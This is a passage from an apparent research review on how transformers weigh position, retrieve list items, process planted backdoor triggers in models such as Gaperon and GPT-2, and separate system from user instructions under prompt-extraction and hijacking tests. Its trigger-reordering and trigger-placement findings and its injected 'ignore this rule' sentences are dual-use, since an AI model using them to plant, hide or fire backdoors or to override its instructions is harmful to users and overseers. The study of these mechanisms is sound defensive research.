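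The theories differ most on positional encodings. Chowdhury argues that efforts to flatten them misunderstand the problem, since the U-shape appears without them. But an untrained model is a poor guide to their effect, because rotating random queries and keys cannot create a preference for nearby tokens. Training can align queries and keys so that certain distances produce high scores, and many trained heads attend at fixed short distances. An encoding can therefore have no effect at the start of training and still contribute to the bias afterward.

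Researchers also disagree about the role of training data. Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to find a matching item in a list of eight. The accuracy curve was U-shaped only in networks that had a positional encoding and were trained on data where the correct item was usually at the start or end of the list. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that the U-shape is built in, because their networks had no residual connections, which the other two theories regard as a source of the last token's advantage. They also measured accuracy, whereas the other theories concern influence.

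### From influence to behavior

Measured influence is the average effect of small changes over many texts. A condition in the middle starts with less influence on the last position than one at either end, so a model may use it less reliably. Some direct evidence for this link comes from Hsieh and colleagues (2024). As Chowdhury recounts, they subtracted the part of a model's attention that depended only on position, and the model then made significantly better use of the middle of the context.

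The link is loose, however, because attention also depends on content, so a phrase that strongly matches a head's query could overcome a large positional disadvantage. None of the three theories predicts when this happens, and Herasimchyk and colleagues leave the connection to task performance for future work.

Training can also change how position affects accuracy, even when the architecture stays the same. *LongCrafter* (2026) compared training datasets on the same two base models, with the relevant document at five positions among 20. Models trained on its own data found the document almost perfectly at every position. With other data, accuracy fell as the document moved later instead of following a U-shape, dropping to about 71% for one version of Llama 3.1 8B and 40% for one version of Qwen2.5-7B. Neither the architecture nor measured influence in ordinary text is therefore enough to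 predict where a particular model will do badly.

Even an accurate prediction of reliability would not identify the heads that carry a behavior. Suppose a layer has two heads. In one model, each head gives 20% of its attention to a trigger, whether the trigger is at the start or in the middle. In another, the first head gives 40% to a trigger at the start and none to one in the middle, and the second head does the reverse. The average over the two heads is 20% in every case. Herasimchyk and colleagues use such averages for layers with several heads, so the two models would be equivalent in their theory. But switching off the first head would remove its contribution for both trigger positions in the first model, and only for a trigger at the start in the second.

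A weaker effect in the middle is equally ambiguous, because the usual head might give the trigger less attention, or a different head might take over and do the job less well. The layers that create the bias may also differ from those that carry out the behavior. *Position Bias Correction is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (2026) cites evidence that early layers are critical in determining which positions receive attention, but a later layer could still detect the trigger or produce the response. Distinguishing these cases requires patching or ablating individual heads while moving the same condition to different positions. Such experiments on list retrieval have found that the mechanism can change in the middle.

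## How models retrieve items from the start, middle and end of a list

How a language model looks up an item in a long list depends on the item's position. Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, showed this with lists of related items, such as objects and the boxes that hold them. In their illustration, a sentence says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the model has to say what Tim loves. Researchers call this task binding because the model must track which food belongs to which person.

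### Three ways to find Tim's tea

Earlier studies, which mostly used lists of two or three pairs, had concluded that models retrieve the answer by its position. Gur-Arieh and colleagues tested this idea against two alternatives:

- **Positional mechanism.** The model works out that Tim is in the fourth pair and retrieves the food from the fourth pair.
- **Lexical mechanism.** The model carries the name "Tim" forward and retrieves the food bound to that name.
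- **Reflexive mechanism.** The model carries a pointer to the answer, "tea", and uses it to find that word in the list.

The causal mask makes the reflexive mechanism useful. Suppose a prompt contains "Tim loves tea", followed by the question "Who loves tea?" A lexical search would need information about tea at the "Tim" token, but that token comes before "tea" and cannot attend to it. The "tea" token can attend to "Tim" and store a pointer to it. When the question mentions tea, the model copies the pointer from the earlier "tea" token to the last token of the prompt, and a later layer follows it to "Tim".

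### Making the mechanisms disagree

On an ordinary prompt, all three mechanisms give the same answer, so the answer doesn't reveal which one the model used. Gur-Arieh and colleagues therefore paired each prompt with a second one that rearranged the list. In the food example, the two prompts are:

| Place in list | Original prompt | Second prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann – ale | Joe – ale |
| 2 | Joe – jam | Ann – pie |
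| 3 | Pete – pie | Pete – jam |
| 4 | Tim – tea | Tim – tea |
| Question | What does Tim love? | What does Ann love? |
| Correct answer | tea | pie |

The researchers ran the model on both prompts in each pair and copied the last token's residual stream vector from the second run into the original run. They copied it at a layer where the model had gathered the information it needed for the search but had not yet retrieved the answer. The later layers then completed the search on the original list.

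In the second prompt, Ann is in the second pair and loves pie. If later layers use the copied vector to look up the second pair, the model answers "jam". If they use it to look up Ann's food, the model answers "ale", and if the vector points to pie, the model answers "pie". An answer of "tea" means the patch had no effect.

The answer "pie" is ambiguous because the copied vector might already contain the answer itself instead of a pointer to it. To check, the researchers used second prompts whose answer was not in the original list, as if Ann loved cod in the example. In gemma-2-2b-it, a small model from Google, patching the usual layer did not make the model give the missing answer, as expected if the vector contained a pointer with nothing to point to. Patching one layer later did make the model give it, so by then the vector contained the answer itself. This also shows that the model can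 name something absent from the list.

### What changes in the middle

The main experiments tested nine models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, on lists of 20 groups. All nine models performed two tasks, and two of the models performed all ten. Some tasks had three items per group, such as a musician, a style of music and an instrument.

When the question in the second prompt was about its first or last group, the patched model almost always answered by position. For groups in the middle, the positional mechanism accounted for only about 20% of the answers in gemma-2-2b-it, and the other two mechanisms became much more important. The model relied mainly on the reflexive mechanism if the answer came first within its group, as the causal mask would suggest, and mainly on the lexical mechanism if the answer came last.

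The figure of 20% understates the influence of position. Many answers matched none of the three predictions exactly but came from groups close to the one that the positional mechanism predicted, so the model still retained approximate information about position. A linear probe also confused groups in the middle, though it separated the first and last easily. The percentages come from runs in which the mechanisms conflict, so they measure how often each signal determines the answer in a conflict, not how often the model would answer correctly with that signal alone.

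Gur-Arieh and colleagues then built a simple formula to predict the patched model's answers. If the positional, lexical and reflexive signals point to groups $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$, the score for answering from group $i$ is

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma(i_P)^2) + w_{\text{lex}}[i_L]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_L\} + w_{\text{ref}}[i_R]\,\mathbf{1}\{i=i_R\}$$

The first term is a bell curve centered on the position. Its width $\sigma$ varies along the list and is greatest for groups in the middle. The other two terms add to the score of a single group each, by an amount that depends on where that group is. A softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The researchers fitted the formula to gemma-2-2b-it on the music task and measured how closely its probabilities matched the model's, on a scale from 0 to 1:

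| Version of the formula | Answer first in group | Answer second | Answer third |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three signals | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Without the lexical signal | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the reflexive signal | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Without the positional signal | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Position only, as a bell curve | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.74 |
| Position only, as one exact place | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
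| Every group equally likely | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper's 95% agreement figure is this similarity score, not the share of answers that the formula gets right. Each distribution the formula had to match was an average over 150 patched runs, which is easier to predict than a single run. The paper compares the full formula with the exact-place version, which scores about 0.44. A version that uses only a blurred position scores much higher than that, so a good part of the improvement comes from allowing the positional signal to be imprecise.

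### Longer and more natural text

The positional signal weakened in the middle of the list as the researchers increased the number of groups from 3 to 20. Longer lists also contain more tokens, so the researchers padded the shorter lists with filler sentences until all were equally long. The pattern hardly changed, which means the number of competing items mattered more than the length of the text. Varying the wording from group to group also made little difference.

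Gur-Arieh and colleagues then put up to 500 tokens of filler between neighboring groups. In gemma-2-2b-it, the balance of mechanisms stayed much the same even when the prompt became ten times as long. With still more filler, the lexical signal weakened and the model relied more on position, even though the positional signal was also becoming less precise. At 10,000 tokens of filler, almost no positional information remained for the first half of the list, except for the first group. They suggest that this combination could explain why models sometimes lose information in the middle of a context.

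### The same layers for every position

An item's position in the list affected the type of signal much more than the layers where the model used it. In layers 16 to 18 of gemma-2-2b-it, the last token held the information needed for the search, whether the question concerned the first group, a middle group or the last group. Patching those layers could redirect the search in all three cases, while patching later layers carried over the finished answer.

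However, the signals reach the last token by different routes. In the list's tokens, the reflexive signal was active in layers 6 to 12, and the positional and lexical signals in layers 12 to 19. The reflexive signal needs an extra step because the pointer must first move from the list to the question. When the researchers blocked that step in layers 8 to 12, accuracy fell to 6%. The lexical signal can come directly from the name in the question. In a test where the model could use this signal, accuracy was still 90% after they stopped the question's key word from attending to any list item. Disabling early layers might therefore affect middle items differently from those at the ends, even though the last stage happens in the same place.

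These patches replaced the whole residual stream vector, so they do not identify the attention heads involved. A single head might use several of the signals. In *Decomposing Query-Key Feature Interactions Using Contrastive Covariances*, Lee, Belinkov and colleagues (2026) developed a way to split a head's query-key match into separate features and used it to isolate binding features in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-4B. So the change in the middle of the list could happen within the same heads, if one feature of the match weakens and another determines where the head attends.

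### The mixture depends on the architecture

All nine models in the original study use RoPE in every layer. *Shifting Mechanisms* (Enouen and Galhotra, 2026) repeated the patching test on 22 models, again with 20 groups. Averaged over all places in the list, position was the most common of the three mechanisms in each of the 13 models that use RoPE uniformly. In the nine models that vary their positional encoding between layers, either the lexical or the reflexive mechanism was the most common. The share of answers explained by position ranged from 46% in Qwen2.5 72B to 13% in Gemma-4 12B, although another 40% of patches in Gemma-4 12B had no effect.

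These models differ in many other ways, so Enouen and Galhotra also compared three small models with the same size and training. The percentages below are from the versions trained on inputs of 16,000 tokens. The last column gives the accuracy of a linear probe that predicted an item's place in the list from the item's vector.

| Design | Positional answers | Lexical answers | Probe accuracy for place |
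|---|---|---|---|
| RoPE, every layer attends to the full input | 17.6 | 56.6 | 94.8 |
| RoPE, half the layers have a sliding window | 19.4 | 46.6 | 91.6 |
| Same windows, no RoPE in full-range layers | 10.0 | 68.6 | 82.7 |

Removing RoPE from the full-range layers made the model rely less on position, but the sliding window alone did not. A probe for the object paired with each item was about 99% accurate in all three designs, so only the information about order had deteriorated. It probably deteriorated because the layers with RoPE could attend to only 128 tokens, while the layers that could attend to the whole list had no explicit signal of position.

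Relying on content makes retrieval less accurate when items resemble each other. In a test with four competing keys that shared two of their four words, the model with RoPE throughout retrieved the right value 84.6% of the time, while the model without RoPE in its full-range layers did so 57.4% of the time. But when the models had to return the values for several keys at once, the model with RoPE throughout scored 35.0% and the other scored 85.7%.

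### Router heads

Another experiment shows how the same few heads can serve many positions. In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt with ten labeled words. In most runs, they added a vector representing a concept to the model's internal state at one of the words, without changing the text. The model had to name the affected position or answer "none".

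In each model, one or two attention heads in a single layer strongly influenced which position the model named. These router heads are in layer 24 of Qwen3-4B, layer 17 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 29 of Gemma-3-12B. At the last token of the prompt, they attend to the token just after the altered word. When Zou and colleagues forced them to attend to the token after a different word instead, Qwen named that word's position in 63% of trials, Llama in 70% and Gemma in 36%. The effect was weaker in Gemma, which still named the altered word's position in 28% of trials.

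A separate group of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers influences whether the model reports a change. Restoring their normal outputs in altered runs raised the share of "none" answers from 24–38% to 61–82%. The researchers also combined gate outputs from a change at one position with router outputs from a change at another. The model then named the router's position in about 38–40% of trials and the gate's position in 3–5%.

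The router heads do something close to positional retrieval. The same heads are used for all ten positions, but where they attend changes. They are also at nearly the same depth as list retrieval. In these three models, Enouen and Galhotra patched layers 24, 16 and 29 respectively, each the last layer before the model retrieved the answer. Neither study tested whether the same heads do both jobs, and part of the match in depth may come from the architecture. In Gemma-3-12B, only one layer in six attends to the full input, and layer 29 is one of them.

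### When the question moves instead of the item

In the list experiments, the question always came last. Moving the question is more like moving an instruction than moving an item within the list is, and it can change the mechanism much more. In *LLMs Process Lists With General Filter Heads*, Sen Sharma, Rogers and colleagues (2025) asked Llama-70B to pick, for example, the fruit from a list of objects. It was 99.32% accurate whether the question came before or after the list.

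When the question came last, the model applied the condition at the end of the prompt. The queries of 79 attention heads, fewer than 2% of the total, represented what to look for, and these heads attended to the matching item. When the researchers blocked these heads from attending to the list, accuracy on questions the model had previously answered correctly fell to 22.5%, compared with 99.6% when they blocked 79 random heads instead.

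When the question came before the list, the model mostly checked each item as it read it and stored the result in that item's vectors. To remove these stored results, Sen Sharma and colleagues replaced each item's vectors with those for the same word in neutral text. Accuracy fell to 46% with the question first, but only to 96% with the question last. The heads that apply the condition at the end were still partly active when the question came first, so the model could use both methods but relied more on the stored results.

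In this case, moving the condition changed which token positions carry the decision and how much the model depended on a particular set of heads, but the model's behavior did not visibly change. An experimenter who studied only prompts with the question last would have missed the marks on the list items.

### From lists to instructions and triggers

List retrieval is a good analogy for following one instruction among many similar ones. For example, a system prompt might give a separate rule for each of 20 types of customer. A customer's message acts as the question, and the model has to find the matching rule. The list experiments suggest that the model would find a rule in the middle of the list mainly by its content, and might confuse it with a neighboring rule if the message matched that content only weakly.

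Such a prompt could also exceed what a small model can keep track of. *In-Context Binding Capacity in Language Models* (Ravulapalli and Chadha, 2026) measured how many pairs open models with up to 12 billion parameters could handle before recall fell halfway to chance. The limit ranged from 3 pairs to at least 24. Ravulapalli and Chadha also caution that a model can recall a rule without following it, so a failure to obey an instruction in the middle may not be a failure of retrieval.

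List retrieval is a weaker analogy for a single planted trigger, such as the Latin phrase in Gaperon. The prompt doesn't include a question about the phrase, and a lone phrase may largely avoid the blurring of the positional signal, which depended more on the number of competing items than on the length of the text. The model also only has to detect that the phrase occurred, not where, so the gate heads are a closer comparison than the router heads. Finally, the response to a trigger doesn't have to be in the prompt, whereas in a list task the model copies its answer from the context.

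## How planted triggers are read, and what moving them does

In 2023, researchers began tracing how very small models respond to planted triggers. Two studies from 2026 give a much fuller account of the language-switching triggers in Gaperon. Both put the trigger at the end of the prompt, so they provide limited evidence about triggers placed earlier.

### A single word in a toy model

Lamparth and Reuel (2023), in *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models*, concluded that the most important parts of a backdoor are early MLPs and the trigger's embedding, the vector a token has before the first layer. Their smallest models had three layers and 338,000 parameters, and produced strings of words without grammar. After a positive word, such a model usually produced another positive word, but after one trigger word it shifted toward negative ones. They measured this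 shift as the share of negative words among the ten most likely next words, which was 35% in a model whose vocabulary had only positive and negative words and 23% in one that also had neutral words.

They then replaced the output of one component at a time with its average over inputs without the trigger. Replacing any of the three MLPs reduced the share of negative words to zero in both models, while replacing the second attention layer raised it to 44% and 63%. Replacing the first attention layer also reduced the share to zero, but the models then stopped producing coherent sequences, so this result is not specific to the backdoor.

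The test inputs explain much of this pattern. Each was two words long, with the trigger second, so the trigger's embedding was already at the position where the model predicts the next word. An MLP there could recognize the trigger without information from any other token. An MLP can recognize a phrase of several tokens only after attention has brought their information together.

Lamparth and Reuel also studied GPT-2 Medium, which has 24 layers and 355 million parameters, with a three-word trigger for toxic text. A separate classifier gave the model's output an average toxicity score of 0.29 with the trigger and 0.03 without it. Replacing single components in the first eight layers changed the score for triggered inputs as follows:

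| Layer | Attention replaced | MLP replaced |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 | 0.00 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.16 |
| 3 | 0.26 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 5 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| 6 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.23 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0.26 | 0.25 |

The first row is hard to interpret because changing the first layer made the text incoherent. In the rows below, the MLPs in layers 2, 3, 4 and 6 have clear effects and the attention layers have small ones. No single MLP accounts for the behavior, and replacing the MLPs in layers 2 and 3 together still left a score of 0.12. Replacing one attention layer may have little effect because several layers jointly combine the three words.

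In another experiment, Lamparth and Reuel kept one MLP fixed during the training that created the backdoor. The score fell to between 0.12 and 0.14, whether that MLP was in layer 2, 13, 16 or 22. But replacing components in layers 9 to 24 of the finished model had no significant effect. So the components that influence how a backdoor forms are not necessarily the ones the finished model depends on.

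### Heads that a trigger shares with ordinary language

Lasnier and colleagues asked whether a trigger gets machinery of its own or uses parts that the model already has. They studied Gaperon models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters, each of which has one trigger for French and another for German. Their prompts began with 20 to 100 words of English from a web page, followed by the trigger. They scored each attention head by patching its average output from runs with the real trigger into a run with a fake one:

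$$\Delta = \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger, head patched}) - \log p(y \mid \text{fake trigger})$$

Here $y$ is the first token of the passage's continuation in French or German. If patching a head doubles the probability of that token, the head's score is log 2, or about 0.69.

To find the heads that matter for ordinary language choice, Lasnier and colleagues ran the same test without triggers. The clean prompt was in French, for example, and the corrupted prompt was in English, while the continuation was French in both cases. They then took the ten highest-scoring heads from each test and compared the lists using the Jaccard index, which divides the number of items that two sets share by the number of different items they contain together. For two lists of ten that share $X$ heads, this is

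$$J = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|} = \frac{X}{20 - X}$$

An index of 0.18 means the lists share three heads (3/17), and 0.43 means they share six (6/14). The index makes the overlap look smaller than a plain percentage would. Lists that share half their heads score only 0.33.

| Lists compared | Model | Jaccard index | Heads shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| French trigger and ordinary French | 8B | 0.33 | 5 |
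| German trigger and ordinary German | 8B | 0.43 | 6 |
| Trigger and ordinary language, full range | All three | 0.18–0.43 | 3–6 |
| French trigger and German trigger | 1B | 0.18 | 3 |
| French trigger and German trigger | 8B | 0.33 | 5 |
| French trigger and German trigger | 24B | 0.43 | 6 |

Two random lists of ten from the 8B model's 1,024 heads would share about 0.1 heads on average. Lasnier and colleagues calculate that the chance of sharing five is below one in a million. Their calculation assumes that every head is equally likely to make either list, but some heads probably influence the next word much more than others, which would make overlap by chance more likely. If only 100 heads could plausibly make either list, two random selections would share three or more heads about 6% of the time, and five or more less than 0.1%. The overlap in the 8B model is convincing even under this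 assumption, but an overlap of three heads is much weaker evidence.

Many of the same heads also stood out for Italian and Spanish, for which Gaperon has no trigger, so they are probably general language heads that the triggers came to use. In the 8B model, head 17 in layer 27 and heads 0 and 2 in layer 30 were on both French lists.

The shared heads also produce similar outputs in the two settings. For the top shared head in each model, Lasnier and colleagues compared the average output after the trigger with the average output after ordinary text in the target language. The cosine similarity (1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles) ranged from 0.37 to 0.80, except for French in the 1B model, where it was 0.13. It was closer to zero between French and German. A head thus adds something like a French signal for French and a German signal for German, whether or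 not a trigger caused it.

Both tests score heads by their effect on the first word in the new language. A head that helps select the output language would therefore appear on both lists, however the model recognized the trigger. The overlap is good evidence of a shared output stage, but it does not show which heads recognize the Latin phrase. In the 8B model, the top trigger heads are mostly in the last third of the layers, well after the phrase first has an effect.

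### How nine tokens become one signal

Lasnier and colleagues patched the residual stream at each trigger token and layer to find where recognition happens. In the 8B model, the signal gathered on the last trigger token within the first 7.5% to 12.5% of the layers, or by about the fourth of 32. In the 24B model, it gathered in the first four to seven layers, even though that model is deeper. They suggest that recognition may always happen in the first few layers, and that any extra layers only pass the result along.

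The German trigger in the 1B model was an exception. Its signal first appeared on a token in the middle of the phrase and moved to the last trigger token around layer 12. Lasnier and colleagues suspect that an attention head copied it there. This is a small effect in one model, but it shows that a trigger's signal can form on one token and move to another in a much later layer. The signal from a trigger at the start of a prompt would need to move in a similar way, but much farther.

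Kulumba and colleagues examined the French trigger in the 8B model more closely. In runs where noise had replaced the trigger, they restored the clean vector at the last position, one layer at a time. The model's preference for French recovered along an S-shaped curve that was steepest at layers 4 and 5, counting from layer 0. Restoring all nine trigger positions at layer 0 brought back almost the full preference. The information was already in the nine tokens at that layer, and attention heads in layers 3 to 7 gathered it at the last position.

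This range starts a little later than the one Lasnier and colleagues found, perhaps partly because the type of corruption differed. Noise greatly reduced recovery at layer 3, and the fake Latin phrases they used probably disturb the model less.

Kulumba and colleagues then tested 128 heads in layers 3 to 6 individually. None recovered more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20% to 25%. When they shuffled the nine trigger tokens, every head's effect was close to zero, so these heads respond to the order of the tokens as well as their presence.

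The small percentages fit the researchers' view that the behavior is distributed across many heads, but they may understate how much it depends on each one. If the switch to French requires information about all three words, restoring one head's contribution could have little effect even though the switch depends on that head. Ablating the same heads while the trigger is present would test this directly.

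In these early layers, the last trigger token attended most strongly to the last four tokens of the phrase, which cover the whole third word and the end of the second. It attended much less to the first word directly. The end of the second word may already contain information about the first, in which case the model would combine the words in stages.

Recognition may also continue past layer 7. In a separate test, Kulumba and colleagues blocked attention to the trigger tokens in different sets of layers and found that layers 0 and 17 were critical. Patching the attention output of layer 17 recovered 22% of the effect on average, though this varied widely between prompts. Lasnier and colleagues likewise list head 26 in layer 17 among the important heads for both the French and the German trigger. But disabling that layer's attention, or its heads one by one, did not reliably stop the switch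 to French, and the layer's role remains unclear. If heads in layer 17 read the trigger tokens directly, moving the trigger could affect the middle of the network as well as its first layers.

### Changing the order of the words

Kulumba and colleagues also rearranged the three Latin words while keeping the tokens within each word in order. The second column below counts how many of the three word pairs keep their original order. For example, the order 3-1-2 keeps the first word before the second but reverses the other two pairs.

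| Order of the words | Pairs in original order | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1-2-3 (original) | 3 | 98.9% |
| 2-1-3 | 2 | 96.6% |
| 1-3-2 | 2 | 96.2% |
| 3-1-2 | 1 | 96.4% |
| 2-3-1 | 1 | 96.4% |
| 3-2-1 | 0 | 69.8% |

Five of the six orders, including the original, worked at least 96% of the time, and complete reversal worked 69.8%. But with all nine tokens scrambled, the model preferred French on only 12% of prompts, compared with 98% for the intact phrase.

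The researchers propose that early heads assemble each word, which requires its tokens to be in order, and that the model then adds the three results. Word order would not matter because a sum is the same in any order. But a pure sum would treat the reversed phrase like any other ordering. Kulumba and colleagues suggest that reversal may put the words outside the positions that later heads usually attend to.

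Another possibility is that some heads detect whether one word comes anywhere before another, and that any one of the three pairs is nearly enough to trigger the behavior. In the table, every order that worked well keeps at least one pair of words in its original order, and only the complete reversal keeps none. This is only a guess, because the table covers just six orders of a single phrase.

Shorter triggers can be more sensitive to order. Sivapiromrat, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found in *Multi-Trigger Poisoning Amplifies Backdoor Vulnerabilities in LLMs* that reversing a two-word trigger made it work much less often, though separated trigger words could still work in models with several similar triggers. The reversal result is compatible with the one for Gaperon, because reversing two words leaves no pair in its original order.

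The rearranged phrases also suggest that the signal does not have to gather on one particular Latin token, since each of the three words came last in at least one order that worked at least 96% of the time. However, Kulumba and colleagues did not trace the heads for the rearranged phrases, and different orders could use different heads. The whole phrase also stayed at the end of the prompt throughout.

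### From the middle layers to French words

Once the signal has gathered at the last position, it stays there through the middle layers, and no MLP visibly strengthens it. Patching a single MLP in layers 5 to 30 worsened the French score by 5% to 20% of the full effect. Kulumba and colleagues attribute this to the method, which puts one clean output into an otherwise corrupted run, rather than to MLPs that suppress French.

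By contrast, patching the MLP in the last layer alone recovered about 63% of the preference for French. This one output, computed after the model has processed the trigger, is therefore enough to restore most of the preference. Kulumba and colleagues describe the 63% as the MLP's share of the total causal effect, but such percentages are not shares that add up to 100%. If they were, the 26 MLPs in layers 5 to 30 would together contribute between −130% and −520%.

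Between these two stages, linear probes for French and English fail to detect the signal. The researchers call the signal orthogonal to ordinary French, meaning at right angles to the direction that separates French from English. Their evidence for this is weaker than their evidence that the probes fail. They estimated the French-English direction from 30 pairs of sentences, and it was consistent from pair to pair only in layers 0 to 5. In layers 16 to 29, where the signal is best hidden, they found no stable French-English direction to compare it with. They therefore base their account mainly on the patching experiments.

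The probes' training data may also explain part of their failure. They were trained on ordinary sentences, in which the next word is in the same language as the text so far. In a triggered prompt, the text so far is English followed by Latin, and only the next word is French. A probe that learned to recognize the language of the text so far would correctly output "English." For the same reason, language probes would be poor at tracking an early trigger's signal through the rest of a prompt.

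This account also helps reconcile the two lists of heads. Kulumba and colleagues looked for heads that combine the Latin tokens, and searched individual heads mainly in the early layers. Lasnier and colleagues ranked heads throughout the network by their effect on the first French or German word, which favors heads close to the output. Early heads that each contribute 3% or less would hardly stand out in that ranking. So the two groups are probably different parts of one process, though no experiment has traced the signal from the first group to the second.

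Moving the trigger could affect the early heads much more than the late heads. The early heads have to attend to the Latin tokens, so their behavior could depend on distance. The late heads help select the output language, which the model has to do wherever the trigger is.

### One token with three roles

In both Gaperon studies, the trigger's last token was also the last token of the prompt. It therefore had three roles: it was one of the trigger's nine tokens, the position where information about the other eight came together, and the decision position. Corrupting this token disrupts all three.

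This confound affects the main evidence for what Kulumba and colleagues call a serial bottleneck. They overwrote the vector at the last position in one layer at a time. When the new vector came from ordinary English words, this removed about 95% of the preference for French, whichever layer they chose. In the last layer, almost any model would behave this way, because the prediction comes directly from that vector. In the first layers, overwriting the vector amounts to deleting the ninth token of the trigger.

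The layers in between are more informative. For example, after the researchers overwrite the last vector in layer 10, the model does not recover the switch to French, even though later heads can still attend to the first eight trigger tokens. However, the overwrite also removes the information from the ninth token, which was not available anywhere else. The model may be unable to rebuild the signal after layer 10, or the first eight tokens may just not be enough to trigger the switch.

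Kulumba and colleagues also separately corrupted the other trigger tokens from layer 28 onward, which had almost no effect. By that stage, the signal no longer depends on those tokens. But it had already reached the position where the model uses it, so this test cannot show what happens when the signal must still move to a distant position.

Suppose a prompt has 50 words of English, then the trigger, then 200 more tokens of English. Because of the causal mask, the vectors at the trigger tokens are the same in every layer as if the prompt had ended with the trigger. The same heads in layers 3 to 7 gather the signal on the trigger's ninth token, and the model would predict French if the text stopped there.

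The causal mask guarantees that the model will recognize the trigger in the same way only if the text before it stays the same. Moving the trigger to the beginning removes the English text that preceded it, so the guarantee doesn't apply.

It is not yet known how the trigger's signal reaches the last token of the longer prompt. If attention heads at that token copy the finished signal from the ninth trigger token, they must do so before the last MLP turns it into a preference for French words, because no attention layer follows that MLP. The copied signal would then be in the form that language probes don't detect.

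Patching could distinguish this route from the alternatives. If the model copies the finished signal directly to the last token, corrupting the ninth trigger token after layer 7 but before the transfer should prevent the switch. If the model recomputes the signal at the last token, heads there should attend to several of the Latin tokens separately. If the signal travels through intermediate tokens, corrupting the trigger after the first transfer should make little difference, because other tokens would already hold copies.

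The model might also not switch languages at all. In the samples of Gaperon's training text that Lasnier and colleagues reproduce, the French or German begins immediately after the trigger. Such examples teach the model to switch at once, and after a few words of French, those words already make more French likely. The examples do little to train the model to carry the trigger's signal through 200 tokens of English. An early trigger would also have to compete with all that English, which ordinary language heads would normally use to predict more English.

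The Gaperon studies therefore cannot show whether the behavior survives a long delay, or which heads would carry the signal if it did.

### What happens when researchers move a trigger

Studies of attacks have compared triggers at the start, middle and end of the input, but mostly by how often the behavior occurs, and their results differ. Shang, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *Forgetting to Forget* that triggers at the start were by far the most effective in models meant to reveal supposedly forgotten knowledge only when triggered, but that position made little difference in ordinary backdoors. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) studied triggers defined by an instruction in the prompt, without any training, in *BadTemplate*. These triggers worked best at the end of the text, almost as well at the start, and least well in the middle.

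These findings are compatible because they concern different behaviors. A model that follows an instruction about a trigger has to locate the instruction, retain its content and detect the trigger in the text. A model with a trained backdoor can have the whole association in its weights. Lower success rates at middle positions also resemble the U-shaped position bias in long contexts, but success rates alone cannot show whether the two have the same cause.

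When a trigger works almost every time at every position, similar success rates are weak evidence that position doesn't matter. One position could still produce a much weaker internal signal than another without visibly changing behavior. Comparing the signal's strength across positions, for example using the difference between French and English scores in Gaperon, could reveal a gap that doesn't show up in success rates.

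When a Llama model picked items from a list, moving the question from after the list to before it changed the main mechanism, while accuracy stayed above 99%. Similarly, a model could use one set of heads to retrieve a nearby trigger and another to retrieve a distant one, even if the trigger's success rate were the same at both distances.

None of these studies moves a trigger within one finished model and compares the attention heads that process it. Shang and colleagues come closest by comparing attention maps for triggers at the start and in the middle of the input. But they trained a separate model for each position, so differences between the maps combine the effects of position and training. The maps also show where attention goes, but not which heads cause the behavior.

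Models may also learn a trigger together with its usual surroundings. In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) found that the most selective triggers, those with which the behavior occurs reliably and without which it seldom occurs, were phrases that resemble system prompts and appear at predictable places in user messages. The study did not vary position separately from wording, and the researchers think the length of these phrases may matter. A model trained on a phrase in only one place could learn that place as part of the condition, and moving the phrase would then weaken the trigger even if the wording stayed the same. Testing this would require giving the same trained model the same phrase at several positions.

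## System prompts, their position and their effect on each layer

In ordinary chats, the system prompt always comes first and has its own role tokens. A model could therefore learn to prioritize either text marked with those tokens or text near the start, and its behavior would look the same either way until the layout changed.

### What models learn when system text always comes first

In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) tested which cue models use, starting with a version of GPT-3.5 they had fine-tuned to rank system instructions above user requests. Each system prompt said when to refuse, and they added a sentence telling the model to ignore that rule, either in the user message or in the system prompt. The model should disregard the sentence in the user message but follow it in the system prompt. The fine-tuned model refused 99.8% of the time with the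 sentence in the user message and 99.2% with it in the system prompt, compared with 100% and 74% for the original model. Fine-tuning had made the model less sensitive to role, probably because it learned to recognize such sentences wherever they appeared.

To prevent this, Wang and colleagues trained models on harmless data and tested them on hostile inputs. The training set had about 2,300 examples with 50 system instructions. Under one instruction, the model must say whether the answer to a question would be a fact, an opinion or a hypothetical, and the user writes, "What if humans could live forever?" The correct reply is "Hypothetical", because the model should classify the question instead of answering it. In the tests, the system prompt is an instruction to check a password, and the user messages are attempts to extract the prompt or gain access without the password.

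The table gives the percentage of tests in which Llama 3 8B followed its system prompt. The last two columns show the results with two remedies, swapped training examples and a gap in position IDs.

| Test set | Original model | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, swapped examples added | Fine-tuned, position gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gandalf Summarization | 10 | 90 | 94 | 85 |
| Gandalf Ignore | 0 | 86 | 94 | 94 |
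| TensorTrust Extraction | 4 | 33 | 96 | 62 |
| TensorTrust Hijacking | 4 | 33 | 72 | 37 |

Ordinary fine-tuning helped a great deal, but it did not teach the model to separate roles. When Wang and colleagues swapped the contents of the system and user messages, the model's answers hardly changed. It followed whichever text resembled a training task, such as a request to check grammar. They therefore added training examples with the contents swapped, which taught the model that either text could be the instruction.

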